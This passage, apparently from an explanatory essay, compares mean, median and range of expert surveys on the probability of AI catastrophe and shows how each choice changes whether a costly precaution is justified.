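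| Mean | 17% | 18.3% | Yes |
| Median | 10% | 10% | No |
| Range with a permissive rule | 1% to 40% | 1% to 25% (middle half) | Either is allowed |

The mean is above the threshold because some researchers gave very high answers. Suppose one respondent in 20 carelessly typed 100% but would have said 20% after thinking about it. Correcting these answers would lower the mean by 4 percentage points to 14.3% and change the advice from yes to no, while the median would still be 10%. But if the high answers are careful judgements, the median leaves out important information, since it would be the same if everyone above 10% were certain of catastrophe.

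The choice of experts matters as much as the choice of average. On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave 5%, or 10% for a world of rapid progress, and the median superforecaster gave 2.4%. All three figures are too low to justify the precaution. In the earlier collaboration, the concerned group's 20% is high enough to justify it, but the sceptics' 0.12% is not.

She also has to check that the estimates are about the loss she wants to prevent. If the precaution would help only against extinction, AI Impacts' figure of 18.3% is too high, because it includes outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered. If she is choosing between regulation and no regulation, she needs estimates that assume no regulation, and forecasters who expect governments to act have given lower ones.

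With the range and a permissive rule, she can decide on other grounds, such as whether the decision is reversible. Many experts fall on either side of 15%, so this freedom may seem appropriate. But if she used the survey's whole range, she would have the same freedom over nearly any precaution, including one that cost 90 units to prevent a loss of 100.

The method matters much less for cheaper precautions. Another commenter on Hanania's article thinks that 2% and 17% chances of extinction call for very similar policies, which is true for a precaution worth taking at any probability above 1%.
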